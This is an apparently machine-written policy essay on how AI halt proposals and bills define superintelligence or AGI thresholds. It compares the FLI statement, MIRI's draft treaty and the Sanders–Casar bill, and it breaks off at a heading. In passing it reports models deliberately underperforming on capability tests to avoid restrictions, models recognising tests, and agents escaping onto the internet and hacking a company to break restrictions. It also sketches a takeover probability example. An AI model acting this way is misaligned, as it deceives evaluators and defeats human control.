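# General intelligence and superintelligence thresholds as triggers for halting AI development

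## What a general-capability trigger is and what it must do

A general-capability trigger is a condition for stopping AI development based on an AI system's overall ability, rather than on one hazard such as weapons design. The simplest example is "Stop when AI becomes smarter than humans." Researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed several versions, mostly because they fear that people could lose control of systems much more capable than themselves. The difficulty is defining the condition precisely enough that countries that distrust each other would stop together when it is met.

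Suppose the United States and China sign an agreement to halt development of any AI system "smarter than humans." An American company then builds a system that proves theorems better than nearly any mathematician and drafts contracts about as well as a competent lawyer, but cannot keep track of a three-month project that an ordinary office manager would finish. The Chinese delegation says the system has crossed the threshold and the company must stop. The Americans reply that a system smarter than humans would be able to run an office. Both sides have read the same test results, and both may be acting in good faith. They disagree about what "smarter" covers, which humans the agreement refers to, and whether a system can qualify if it is strong in several areas but weak in one.

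Even within a single area, the phrase is imprecise. In his 2016 reference entry *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky distinguishes "par-human" performance (about as good as most people, better in places and worse in others), "weakly superhuman" performance (usually better than everyone and always better than most people) and "strongly superhuman" performance (better than everyone by a significant margin). The system in the example is roughly weakly superhuman at theorems, par-human at contracts and below human level at managing projects.

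Each delegation could also cite respectable experts. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) cites both a 2026 *Nature* article by Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues, which holds that AI already has human-level intelligence, and writers who doubt that anyone can build such AI.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work. Definitions differ on which people it is compared with, which work counts and how well it must perform. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, defines AGI in its glossary as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter, which Kolt quotes, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." A system that only equals people at every cognitive task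 would meet the report's definition but not OpenAI's, which requires outperforming them. OpenAI's definition, but not the report's, would cover a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most paid work but fails at a quarter of all cognitive tasks.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds people across most or all cognitive work, and its definitions vary in the same ways.

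A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most advanced systems of its day, so the standard rises whenever a developer builds something better. The term is therefore useful for specifying whose models inspectors should examine, but poorly suited to setting a fixed threshold. Inspectors would probably rely on benchmarks, which compare systems on a standard set of tasks. They might also use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, as a rough proxy for its capability.

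A halt is a binding agreement among several states or developers to stop training or developing more capable AI systems. Existing systems can stay in use. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty under which people would keep using current AI while a coalition led by the United States and China stopped further advances, chiefly by limiting training compute and some research. Countries could also agree to milder restrictions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes limits on the size of new training runs that range from slight restrictions to a full stop, and finds that in either case each side needs a way to check on the other.

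An agreement on halting AI development can use a general-capability condition as a tripwire, letting development continue until some system meets the condition. It can also ban anyone from building such a system from the start. In both cases, someone has to examine a particular system and decide whether it meets the condition.

### From Good's machine to the halt proposals

The idea of a machine that surpasses people at everything is much older than any plan to forbid it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent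 machine would then be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in a later book excerpted on Bookmate).

The argument depends on the word "all". Many later definitions loosen it to "most", and then the second step no longer follows, because a machine could surpass people in most fields and still be mediocre at designing AI. Conversely, a system that excelled at AI design but little else might start the same process without meeting Good's definition.

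The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its modern name and described it in two slightly different ways. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, and he counted social skills and wisdom among them as well as scientific creativity. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* described an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest." The later wording uses humans in general as the benchmark instead of the best human brains, and leaves open whose interest determines which domains count.

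Bostrom's 1998 definition also excluded companies and the scientific community. He reasoned that they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation. A network of computers could still qualify. Kolt quotes the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei uses for many AI models working together. The 1998 definition does not settle whether such a group is one intellect or something more like a company, and a treaty that borrowed the definition would have to settle that question.

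Good and Bostrom wrote their definitions to help foresee a development, not to give governments a rule to enforce. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI that collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, separates definitions that help people study a technology from definitions that help them regulate it. A forecast can still be useful when its readers picture somewhat different machines, but the same ambiguity would probably make a condition that obliges a government to close its laboratories unworkable.

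Capability thresholds moved quickly into regulatory proposals. A 2023 open letter, quoted in a draft bill from Sanders's Senate office (2026), asked for a six-month pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Its threshold was therefore an existing product rather than human ability. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* returned to human comparison in October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Scher and colleagues published their draft treaty the following month. In September 2026, two members of the US Congress, Sanders and Casar, proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, whose definition of superintelligence includes systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks.

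### General or hazard-specific

The alternative is a hazard-specific trigger, which is tied to a particular danger, such as a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen or one that can copy itself to outside servers and keep running there. Several leading developers already have thresholds of this kind in their safety frameworks, and these oblige the company to take specified precautions.

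Supporters of a general trigger start from loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven relevant capabilities, including acting autonomously on long plans, deception, persuasion, evading oversight and self-replication. It notes that to cause loss of control, a system would have to use several of these in combination, over long periods and in real-world conditions. That combination more or less amounts to broad competence. Separate thresholds for each hazard could miss a system that stayed a little below every one of them.

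This is a good reason to assess abilities together, but it does not quite show that the trigger must be general. A drafter could require the listed capabilities jointly without including unrelated skills such as poetry or tax law. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work along these lines, which makes loss-of-control risk more concrete by tracking autonomous replication, resistance to shutdown and a few similar abilities. But for any such list, experts do not agree on which combination of abilities, or what level of them, would suffice.

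A stronger argument for a general trigger is that it does not depend on a complete list of hazards. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* generally favours risk-based definitions for regulation, but concedes that nobody can be confident of having named every dangerous capability in advance. Scher and colleagues add that a halt they designed to prevent AI takeover would also reduce the risks of mass unemployment, misuse and instability between states, so governments could support it for different reasons.

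There is also a diplomatic argument. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, writes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, and that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition. A ban on AI that finds software flaws, by contrast, would deprive each side of a tool it may want. But Browne's reasoning covers only uncontrollable systems, so it weakens as the threshold is lowered. A system slightly above human level might be controllable and enormously profitable, in which case rivals' interests would diverge again.

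The main objection to general triggers is that they are vague. According to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, people use "AGI", "strong AI" and "human-level AI" inconsistently and often interchangeably, and rules that rest on such words risk covering too much or too little. Courts in many countries would read the terms by their ordinary meaning, whatever specialists intended. People also tend to treat "real AGI" as always just around the corner, which would help a government that preferred not to stop to claim that the threshold had not been reached. The review defends such terms by comparing them to "the environment", which is also imprecise but doesn't make environmental policy meaningless. That defence seems right for a field of policy, but it helps much less with a trigger, which has to give a yes or a no about one system on one date.

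The other objection is the loss of AI's benefits. In ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), Daniel Castro, who heads the Washington technology think tank, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower prices. He does not estimate the loss, but the objection is especially strong against general triggers. A rule against help with pathogens leaves most of medicine alone, whereas a rule against general ability stops good and bad uses together, because both rely on the same ability. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty forgoes beneficial capabilities and argue that racing towards superintelligence is worse. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely has little reason to accept that trade-off.

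According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control requires a system that has the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use it, and a deployment that gives it the necessary access. A trigger based on capability alone will therefore stop some systems that would never have done any harm. Defenders of such a trigger can answer that propensity is even harder to establish than capability, since models now regularly recognise when they are being tested.

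### Five tests for a trigger

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* reports the legal scholar Jonas Schuett's view that a legal definition should be neither overinclusive nor underinclusive, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Timing and cheating matter more in a halt between rivals than in most domestic law. With those added, a trigger has to pass five tests.

1. It fires before the harm. A condition that only a finished superintelligence can meet gives no warning, because the system people feared already exists when the result comes in. What counts is the lead time, the interval between the trigger firing and the moment the feared system would exist. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research, since they think such systems could produce substantially superhuman ones within months or a few years.

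2. Rivals reading the same evidence reach the same verdict. "Scores above the median of a thousand adults on each of these ten exams" would pass, whatever its other faults, and "smarter than humans" fails. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause on its own might buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, so a state that stops on a disputed verdict could give up its lead for very little safety.

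3. It catches the dangerous systems. A missed alarm is a trigger staying silent on a system it was meant to stop. Imagine AI that is better than anyone at breaking into computers and designing new AI, and hopeless in company. Bostrom's 1998 definition counts social skills, and a lawyer could argue from it that this system is exempt.

4. It spares the permitted ones. A false alarm is the opposite error, and lowering the line to avoid missed alarms usually produces more of them. American export controls of the 1990s defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed that ordinary progress soon overtook. Officials had to raise the figure six times within a decade, and *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* suggests that the rule may have ended up harming national security by holding back the domestic industry.

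5. It is hard to game. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s forbade placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a system that could carry nuclear warheads through space without, strictly speaking, putting them there. With AI, the thing under test may join in. In some experiments that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions.

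## How halt proposals word the thing they would forbid

Proposals to forbid superintelligence vary in how they define it. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025. The institute's own press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines the word slightly differently from the statement. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give a third definition in Article II of their draft treaty, and Sanders and Casar used a fourth in the summary of their bill on 3 September 2026. They introduced the bill itself on 23 September, and Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes a definition that looks narrower than the summary's.

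Anyone who writes such a definition makes five choices, sometimes without noticing.

- Match or exceed. A system as good as people at everything meets a "match" standard and fails an "exceed" standard.
- Which humans. The reference group, meaning the people against whom inspectors compare the system, could be average adults, skilled workers or the best living experts.
- How many domains. The wording may require all kinds of cognitive work, most of them, or some looser quantity such as "a broad range".
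- Present or modified. Some wordings count only what a system can do now, and others also count what it could do after an easy change, such as a short round of extra training.
- Ability or outcome. An outcome definition names a system by what it could bring about, such as the destruction of humanity, instead of by how well it performs.

| Text | Match or exceed | Which humans | How many domains | Present or modified | Ability or outcome |
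|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute statement | Exceed "significantly" | All | Essentially all tasks | Present | Ability |
| Press release by Hardin | Exceed | All | Most tasks | Present | Ability |
| Scher and colleagues, introduction | Exceed "substantially" | Unspecified | All tasks | Present | Ability |
| Draft treaty, Article II | Enough to cause the outcome | Unspecified | Whichever the outcome needs | Present | Outcome |
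| Sanders and Casar, 3 September summary | Match or exceed | Unspecified | A broad range | Either | Either |
| Bill of 23 September, as Stan describes it | Exceed | Unspecified | Most | Not reported | Either |

Only the Future of Life Institute specifies which humans it means. The other wordings compare the system with "humans" or "human cognitive performance" and don't specify whether that means a typical adult or a Nobel laureate.

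### A definition for a campaign

The institute describes superintelligence as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This description appears in an introductory paragraph about what leading AI companies say they want to build. The call itself, which more than 71,000 people have signed, uses the word "superintelligence" without defining it.

Taken literally, the phrase sets a very high bar. "All humans" includes the best person alive at each task, so a system that outperformed every radiologist except three would not yet qualify in radiology. "Significantly" adds a margin, and "essentially all" allows only a few gaps. The full phrase describes roughly what Yudkowsky calls strongly superhuman performance, extended to almost everything people do with their minds. If a halt took effect only when a system met this description, the system it was meant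 to prevent would already be running.

The institute wants to prohibit development, though, so in principle a regulator could act before a project reached the threshold. The regulator would then have to show that the project was heading there, which developers can easily dispute. For example, a company that trains a model somewhat better than its last one can always describe it as a better coding assistant.

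Hardin's press release defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks", where the statement says "essentially all". A system that beat everyone alive at 60% of cognitive tasks and was mediocre at the rest would meet the press release's definition but fall well short of the statement's. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), which reported the launch, explained superintelligence as AI "vastly more capable than humans", a definition that doesn't mention tasks.

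The signatories Hardin quotes seem to have had different machines in mind. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, writes about AGI and never mentions superintelligence. The actor Stephen Fry says superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control, so his definition includes uncontrollability. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the statement is not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only asks developers to meet adequate safety requirements first.

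This vagueness probably helped the campaign. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, could both sign without agreeing on how many tasks count as "essentially all". A government that copied the sentence into a treaty would have to settle that question later, during a dispute with a rival over a particular system.

### Two texts that can live with a loose definition

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, describes the bill's definition of artificial superintelligence as covering long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. Because the definition requires autonomy, there would be a good case for exempting the American system in the earlier example,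 which proved theorems brilliantly but lost track of a three-month project.

S. 2938 does not ban superintelligence, so it is missing from the table and nobody would need to argue that case under it. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the largest models would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Anyone who deployed such a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. These duties depend on a compute figure, which officials can check without deciding how intelligent the model is. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of the covered models, but it would take effect only after a joint resolution approving it became law.

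The bill would have officials study superintelligence. The programme would help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach it, and would draw up options for "preventing or managing" it, including nationalisation, if it "seems likely to arise". That condition is quite sensible about timing, since officials would prepare options before the system exists. People could disagree about what "likely" means, but at worst the report would arrive late. In a halt agreement, the same disagreement could end with one side stopping and the other carrying on.

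Scher and colleagues want a binding ban, so they face the problem that Hawley and Blumenthal avoid. Their introduction describes ASI as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Article II of their draft treaty instead defines it by an outcome, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

The switch makes sense because the authors are worried about destruction, and an outcome definition covers any system capable of it, including one that is bad at poetry or office politics. It also exempts a system that outperforms everyone at harmless work. But apart from the legal case against such definitions, no laboratory can run the decisive test, which would mean observing a model destroy humanity. Inspectors can measure whether a model finds software flaws or designs proteins, but a government that wants its model to pass can challenge any inference from those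 smaller tests to the large outcome.

Under the draft treaty, anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond its limits is presumed to be aiming at superintelligence. Once officials have proved that someone did this, they must treat the aim as established.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the amount above which the draft prohibits training, and explains that it wanted better translation software. Under the presumption, inspectors need to establish how large the run was and whether the treaty authorities had approved it, but not what the model can do. Chip records and electricity use help show the size, and the authorities know what they approved. Without the presumption, the other side would have to argue that the model, or the one after it, could destroy humanity, and the laboratory would produce experts who disagreed.

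The treaty's definition of superintelligence can stay loose because it explains what the treaty is for, while the limits on training runs decide most cases. Two governments with quite different ideas of superintelligence could still agree that a particular run was five times too large.

The presumption would produce false alarms. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train DeepSeek-R1, a model already in wide use. A company that repeated that training run under the treaty would be treated as if it were pursuing superintelligence, although DeepSeek-R1 has not caused a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues deliberately choose low limits because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Their choice makes sense if the presumption is read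 as a legal device rather than a factual claim about what each developer intends.

The presumption's effect also depends on whether an accused developer may rebut it. If the developer can do so by showing that its model only translates text, the parties must again argue about capability, though the developer now bears the burden of proof. That would still help inspectors, but a determined state could contest every case. If no evidence can overturn the presumption, Article II's definition of superintelligence hardly affects the outcome for large training runs.

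The definition still matters for research. The draft limits training, but it also prohibits research that "advances toward artificial superintelligence", and research has no measure comparable to total training compute. For example, a mathematician might find a way to train models on a tenth of the usual data, which might improve weather forecasts but also bring superintelligence closer. Interviews and whistleblowers, which Scher and colleagues rely on for verification here, could reveal what she is working on but not settle whether the draft prohibits it. The two governments would therefore still need a common understanding of superintelligence, or at least a list of forbidden topics.

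### The Sanders–Casar bill and its two wordings

Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary provides for up to 20 years in prison for people who violate or try to circumvent their permanent ban on superintelligence, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The ban has no compute limit to supplement its definition, though a separate, temporary pause on advanced AI does use one. To avoid violating the ban, an engineer would need to know in advance whether the next model would be superintelligent.

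The summary defines a system as superintelligent if it meets either of two clauses. The capability clause covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The outcome clause covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and the summary counts "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as one way of doing that.

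Three weeks later the definition seemed to have changed, and none of four descriptions of it uses the word "match". Stan describes the introduced bill's capability clause as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes AI that "exceeds human cognition across domains". The Associated Press report in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) refers to a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Wu's *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026) refers to AI that "exceeds human capabilities".

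The absence of "match" is not strong evidence that the bill omits it, because journalists could easily shorten "match or exceed" to "exceed". The sponsors also used shorter wording on the same day as the summary, when the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* described the target as systems that "surpass human intelligence". "Match" may well have survived in the bill, and a lawyer should check the enacted or introduced text before relying on its absence.

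Stan's "most" in place of "a broad range" is better evidence of redrafting, since a need to save space wouldn't explain the change. The outcome clause probably changed too. The Associated Press version keeps most of the summary's phrasing but adds "destruction" before "disempowerment", and Stan's account also includes destruction. Neither account mentions the US government. If the sponsors removed that reference, they made the text a better model for a treaty, since China would be unlikely to sign a definition that singles out threats to the US government. "Undermining" a government is also a fairly weak criterion that an effective propaganda tool might meet.

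Suppose the reports are right and the capability clause now requires a system to exceed humans in most domains. The effect is easiest to see with a made-up test. Divide cognitive work into 20 domains and compare each system with competent professionals in each one. "Most" then means at least 11 domains. "A broad range" has no natural number, so take it to mean at least 8. If M is the number of domains in which a system matches or exceeds people, and E is the number in which it exceeds them, the two tests are:

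- 3 September summary: M ≥ 8
- 23 September bill, as reported: E ≥ 11

Because E can never be larger than M, every system that meets the reported September 23 test also meets the summary's, but a system could meet only the summary's.

| Invented system | Falls short | Matches | Exceeds | 3 September summary | 23 September bill, as reported | Future of Life Institute statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
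| Human equal | 0 | 20 | 0 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Strong generalist with gaps | 4 | 12 | 4 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Uneven system | 11 | 0 | 9 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Mostly superhuman system | 5 | 3 | 12 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Expert in hacking, virology and AI design | 17 | 0 | 3 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Far better than every expert in everything | 0 | 0 | 20 | Covered | Covered | Covered |

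The wording of the clause determines whether it bans a system that equals humans, a strong generalist or a system with uneven abilities. Developers would reach these systems before the others, so the wording could also determine whether the ban starts to restrict them now or several model generations later.

The result for the uneven system depends on a guess about what "broad" means. If a court took "a broad range" to mean 10 domains instead of 8, the system would fall outside the summary's wording too. "Most" requires much less guesswork, because two readers who agree on the list of domains will agree on what counts as a majority. But they still have to agree on the list, and a lawyer who split mathematics into six domains and counted management as one could move several of these systems across the line without changing any test scores.

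The system with superhuman skill in hacking, virology and AI design meets none of the capability tests in the table, though it is arguably the most frightening of the six. Only the outcome clause could cover it, which is presumably why the bill has both a capability clause and an outcome clause. To use the outcome clause, a prosecutor would have to show that superhuman skill in those three fields is enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which raises the same difficulty as Article II.

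"Match" and "exceed" differ partly in how much evidence they require. Suppose skilled workers complete 80 of 100 test tasks and a system completes 83 of 100 similar tasks. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is about 5.5 percentage points, so a three-point lead shows very little. A regulator applying "match or exceed" could reasonably say that the system has reached human level. A regulator applying "exceed" would have to wait until the system completed about 90 of 100 tasks before the usual statistical test ruled out luck. Competent people also make almost no mistakes at some jobs, such as adding up an invoice. A system can be faster at these jobs but can hardly be more accurate, so unless speed counts, it might never meet an "exceed" standard in those domains.

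None of the four news reports mentions the summary's "can easily be modified" language. Without that language, a developer could train the mostly superhuman system, add a layer that made it refuse work in five of its twelve strongest domains, and argue that the ban didn't apply because the system now exceeded people in only seven. If the layer could be removed in an afternoon, it would offer little protection, and the summary's wording would still cover the system.

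Whether a model is easy to modify depends on what other people know. A lawful model could become unlawful, without any change by its developer, because a student published a cheap way to improve it. A more precise rule might count only modifications that cost at most, for example, 1% of the original training and use methods known when the developer finished training. Developers would like that rule more than inspectors would, because it would ignore methods discovered later, which can be just as dangerous.

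### Whether the ban covers AGI as well

The most obvious objection to the summary's wording is that it bans AGI under another name. Roll Call notes that people generally use "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses AGI. But the summary also counts the human equal in the table as superintelligent, even though it never exceeds anyone at anything.

S. 2604, a Senate bill of July 2025 on the effects of AGI on national defence, uses nearly the same words to define AGI. According to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, the bill defines AGI as systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". "Most" is, if anything, a stricter standard than the Sanders and Casar summary's "broad range". A system that equalled people in 9 of 20 domains would arguably be superintelligent for Sanders and Casar but not yet AGI under S. 2604.

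How much this matters depends on why someone wants the ban. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research. For them, a definition that covered AGI would be mislabeled but would at least trigger the ban in time, though it might even be too lenient, since a system could become able to automate AI research before it matched people in other fields. Someone who expects human-level AI to remain controllable for decades would see the same definition as a ban on an extremely useful product.

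The label also affects claims of public support. Hardin reports a US poll in which 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. This result doesn't show that 64% would ban a system about as capable as an ordinary office worker.

Besides objecting to the loss of benefits, Castro argues in the ITIF statement on the bill that many of the worst risks are speculative, so safety research and testing should go on alongside development. He also argues that China would not stop just because the United States did, so an American ban would give Beijing a strategic advantage "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". Castro was responding to the announcement of 3 September and did not discuss the definition. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted at the time that the sponsors had not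 released the full text.

Castro describes the bill as a ban on "future advances" in AI. That description fits the temporary pause, and it nearly fits a permanent ban that begins at human level. It is much less accurate if the permanent ban applies only to systems that exceed people in most domains, because developers could then improve their products considerably before reaching that threshold. The narrower wording therefore partly addresses his complaint about lost benefits, but not his point about China, which would apply to any ban that one country adopted alone.

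The sponsors have mostly defended the bill's aim and said little about its wording. Sanders asked the Associated Press whether people really want a superintelligence that could "act independently of human control" once it became smarter than them. Casar said Congress should ban "AI systems too powerful to control". He also told reporters the bill would not pause all AI, and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Their answer on China is to seek international agreements, which the bill would require the new AI department to pursue with the State Department. Sanders also urged Trump to discuss a ban with President Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. According to Casar, some people in the tech industry and elsewhere oppose a mandatory American pause without such an agreement.

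The sponsors' concern, then, is control, but the capability clause never mentions it. Under the summary, a human-level system would be illegal even if it reliably obeyed its operators. The capability clause would allow a weaker system that escaped its operators, though the outcome clause might not. The sponsors' main example involves weaker systems. Their press release says that in July more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet without permission and coordinated to break the restrictions the company had placed on them. Axios adds that the agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in search of answers to an assignment.

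According to a press release from the bill's sponsors, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" if its technology went beyond what it could operate safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Both promises compare a system with the safeguards around it, not with human ability. The bill tries to address safety too, with a list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" that includes deceiving humans. The list ties the ban more closely to actual danger but also makes it harder to claim that the ban concerns only superintelligence.

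Some people who share the sponsors' worries also disagree about the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, backed it, arguing that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

### When the White House calls all AI "Super Intelligence"

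"Superintelligence" is the obvious word for a halt proposal to define, but since September 2026 it has had a second official meaning in the United States. According to Roll Call, President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. The day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their ban, he declared that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". On 29 September he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their name for AI in general. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order did not change the legal definition of AI.

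An American official who follows the order would therefore use "Super Intelligence" for a hospital's scheduling software. If the same official negotiated a treaty to prohibit superintelligence, its wording would seem to forbid that software too. The negotiators would understand the difference, and they could define the term in a definitions article. But senators, journalists and voters might not read the definition, and opponents of the treaty could easily tell them that the president had agreed to give up AI.

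Banning "superintelligence" by name could create a political problem worse than the confusion over the term. Trump has told the public that superintelligence is a race the United States is winning and must win. A president who later accepted a ban on it would appear to concede that race, even if the treaty covered only systems that no one had built.

The term would also make American conduct harder for other countries to interpret. Suppose Chinese analysts find a budget line for a new "Super Intelligence" programme at the Department of Energy. That would be strong evidence of a forbidden project under the older usage, but under the executive order the programme could be a chatbot that answers questions about grants. The analysts would have to look at chips, staff and training runs to find out, and a government that wanted to hide a forbidden project could do so under that name.

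Drafters can avoid much of the difficulty of defining intelligence by leaving the word out. A treaty could prohibit "covered systems" and define them in an annex. S. 2938 similarly places its duties on an "advanced artificial intelligence system" rather than on anything called intelligent in the ordinary sense. But a ban on "covered systems" would be much harder to campaign for than a ban on superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people have signed a call to prohibit.

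## How precise a treaty definition has to be

A treaty that bans "covered systems" needs an annex specifying which systems those are, and people who want a ban disagree about how exact the annex must be. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025), Katalina Hernández, a lawyer who has worked for multinational technology companies, argues that it needs thresholds as precise as those she sees in nuclear treaties. She was partly answering *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024), in which the blogger tsvibt suggested that courts already handle concepts just as hard to define.

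### The case for measurable precursors

Campaigners often describe the AI they want to ban as anything that could lead to human extinction. Hernández writes that if the law defines such AI only by that result, "the rule cannot trigger until after the damage is done", and nobody would be left to enforce it. She wants the law to ban precursors instead, and offers autonomous replication, acquiring resources at scale and systematic deception only as illustrations.

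She also worries that companies would exploit a vague definition. With murder law, society survives an occasional wrong verdict, and the threat of prison keeps most people from coming close to breaking it. But she expects an AGI ban to resemble the EU's AI Act, which relies mainly on fines and, as she reads it, lets companies keep building prohibited systems internally. Companies would then treat the ban the way multinationals treat tax law, staying just within it while doing "maybe 80%" of what lawmakers wanted to prevent.

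A fine has to be larger to deter companies when the definition is vague. Suppose a company gains G from a system that may or may not be banned, and a court rules against it with probability p and imposes a fine F. The fine deters the company only if p × F > G. If the system is worth $10 billion and the company's lawyers put the chance of losing at 30%, the fine has to exceed about $33 billion. With an exact definition, a company that is plainly over the line will almost certainly lose once it is caught, so a fine slightly above $10 billion is enough. Prison changes the calculation because executives can't pass a sentence on to shareholders.

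Her legal examples support her argument less well. She cites three kinds of law that can punish a risky state of affairs before any harm occurs and regardless of intent: European data protection law, which fines companies for inadequate security; European product liability law, which covers defective products; and American export controls on restricted software. Only the export controls rely on a list. Regulators and courts have applied the vague terms "adequate" and "defective" for years. The examples therefore show that a law can act early, but not that it needs an exact definition to do so.

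tsvibt makes a similar point about murder, which depends on what the killer intended and believed, though nobody can observe either directly. A company founded to build a nuclear bomb and blow up a city would presumably be in trouble while its staff were still doing theory on a whiteboard. A ban could also slow research even if it had gaps, since researchers like to publish and want society to approve of their work. But tsvibt, who admits to knowing "roughly nothing about policy", sees a problem with developers who say they are building a scientific tool that is good at thinking and bad at acting, because a ban would have to cover that tool too.

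Hernández and tsvibt disagree less than it appears. Hernández told tsvibt that she agreed with the essay's ideas and that they had inspired much of her own post. When another commenter objected that most proposals for a ban restrict training compute or chips, she conceded that her claim about outcome definitions was "probably too broad" and said she had been referring to the language campaigners use.

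### Judging an ability before anyone uses it

Her argument about timing is also too strong if we take it literally. "Could destroy humanity" describes an ability, and people often judge abilities in advance. Engineers, for example, rate the load a bridge can bear without making it collapse. The outcome definition in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty can therefore apply to a system that has never harmed anyone, but it is difficult to decide what would count as evidence that a system has this ability.

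Inspectors could test parts of the feared ability, such as breaking into a copy of a power company's network or running a business unsupervised for months. They could also set the system loose in a sealed simulation and see how far it gets. But two governments could accept every test result and still disagree about whether the system meets the definition. Suppose experts agree that a takeover would need six steps, and the system succeeds at each step 80% of the time in tests. With one attempt per step, it completes the plan with probability 0.8^6, or about 26%. With up to three independent attempts per step, its chance per step rises to 1 − 0.2^3 = 99.2%, and its chance of completing the plan to about 95%. The governments might disagree about which figure applies because one thinks people would notice the first failure and prevent further attempts, and the other doesn't.

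A treaty could settle this by naming the tests and the pass mark. But then it would be banning precursors, as Hernández recommends.

Another option is to make the developer prove that a system is not AGI. A commenter on Hernández's post suggests treating every system as AGI unless it is verifiably incapable, for example because it learned only from protein structures. Someone replied that by the same logic a glass of tap water is a nuclear weapon. A third person pointed out that some things are easy to rule out as nuclear weapons, such as anything that existed in 1925 or weighs less than a kilogram. Similar exclusions would work quite well for narrow AI but much less well for general models, because physicists can measure a critical mass and nobody knows the equivalent for AGI.

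### Rules and standards

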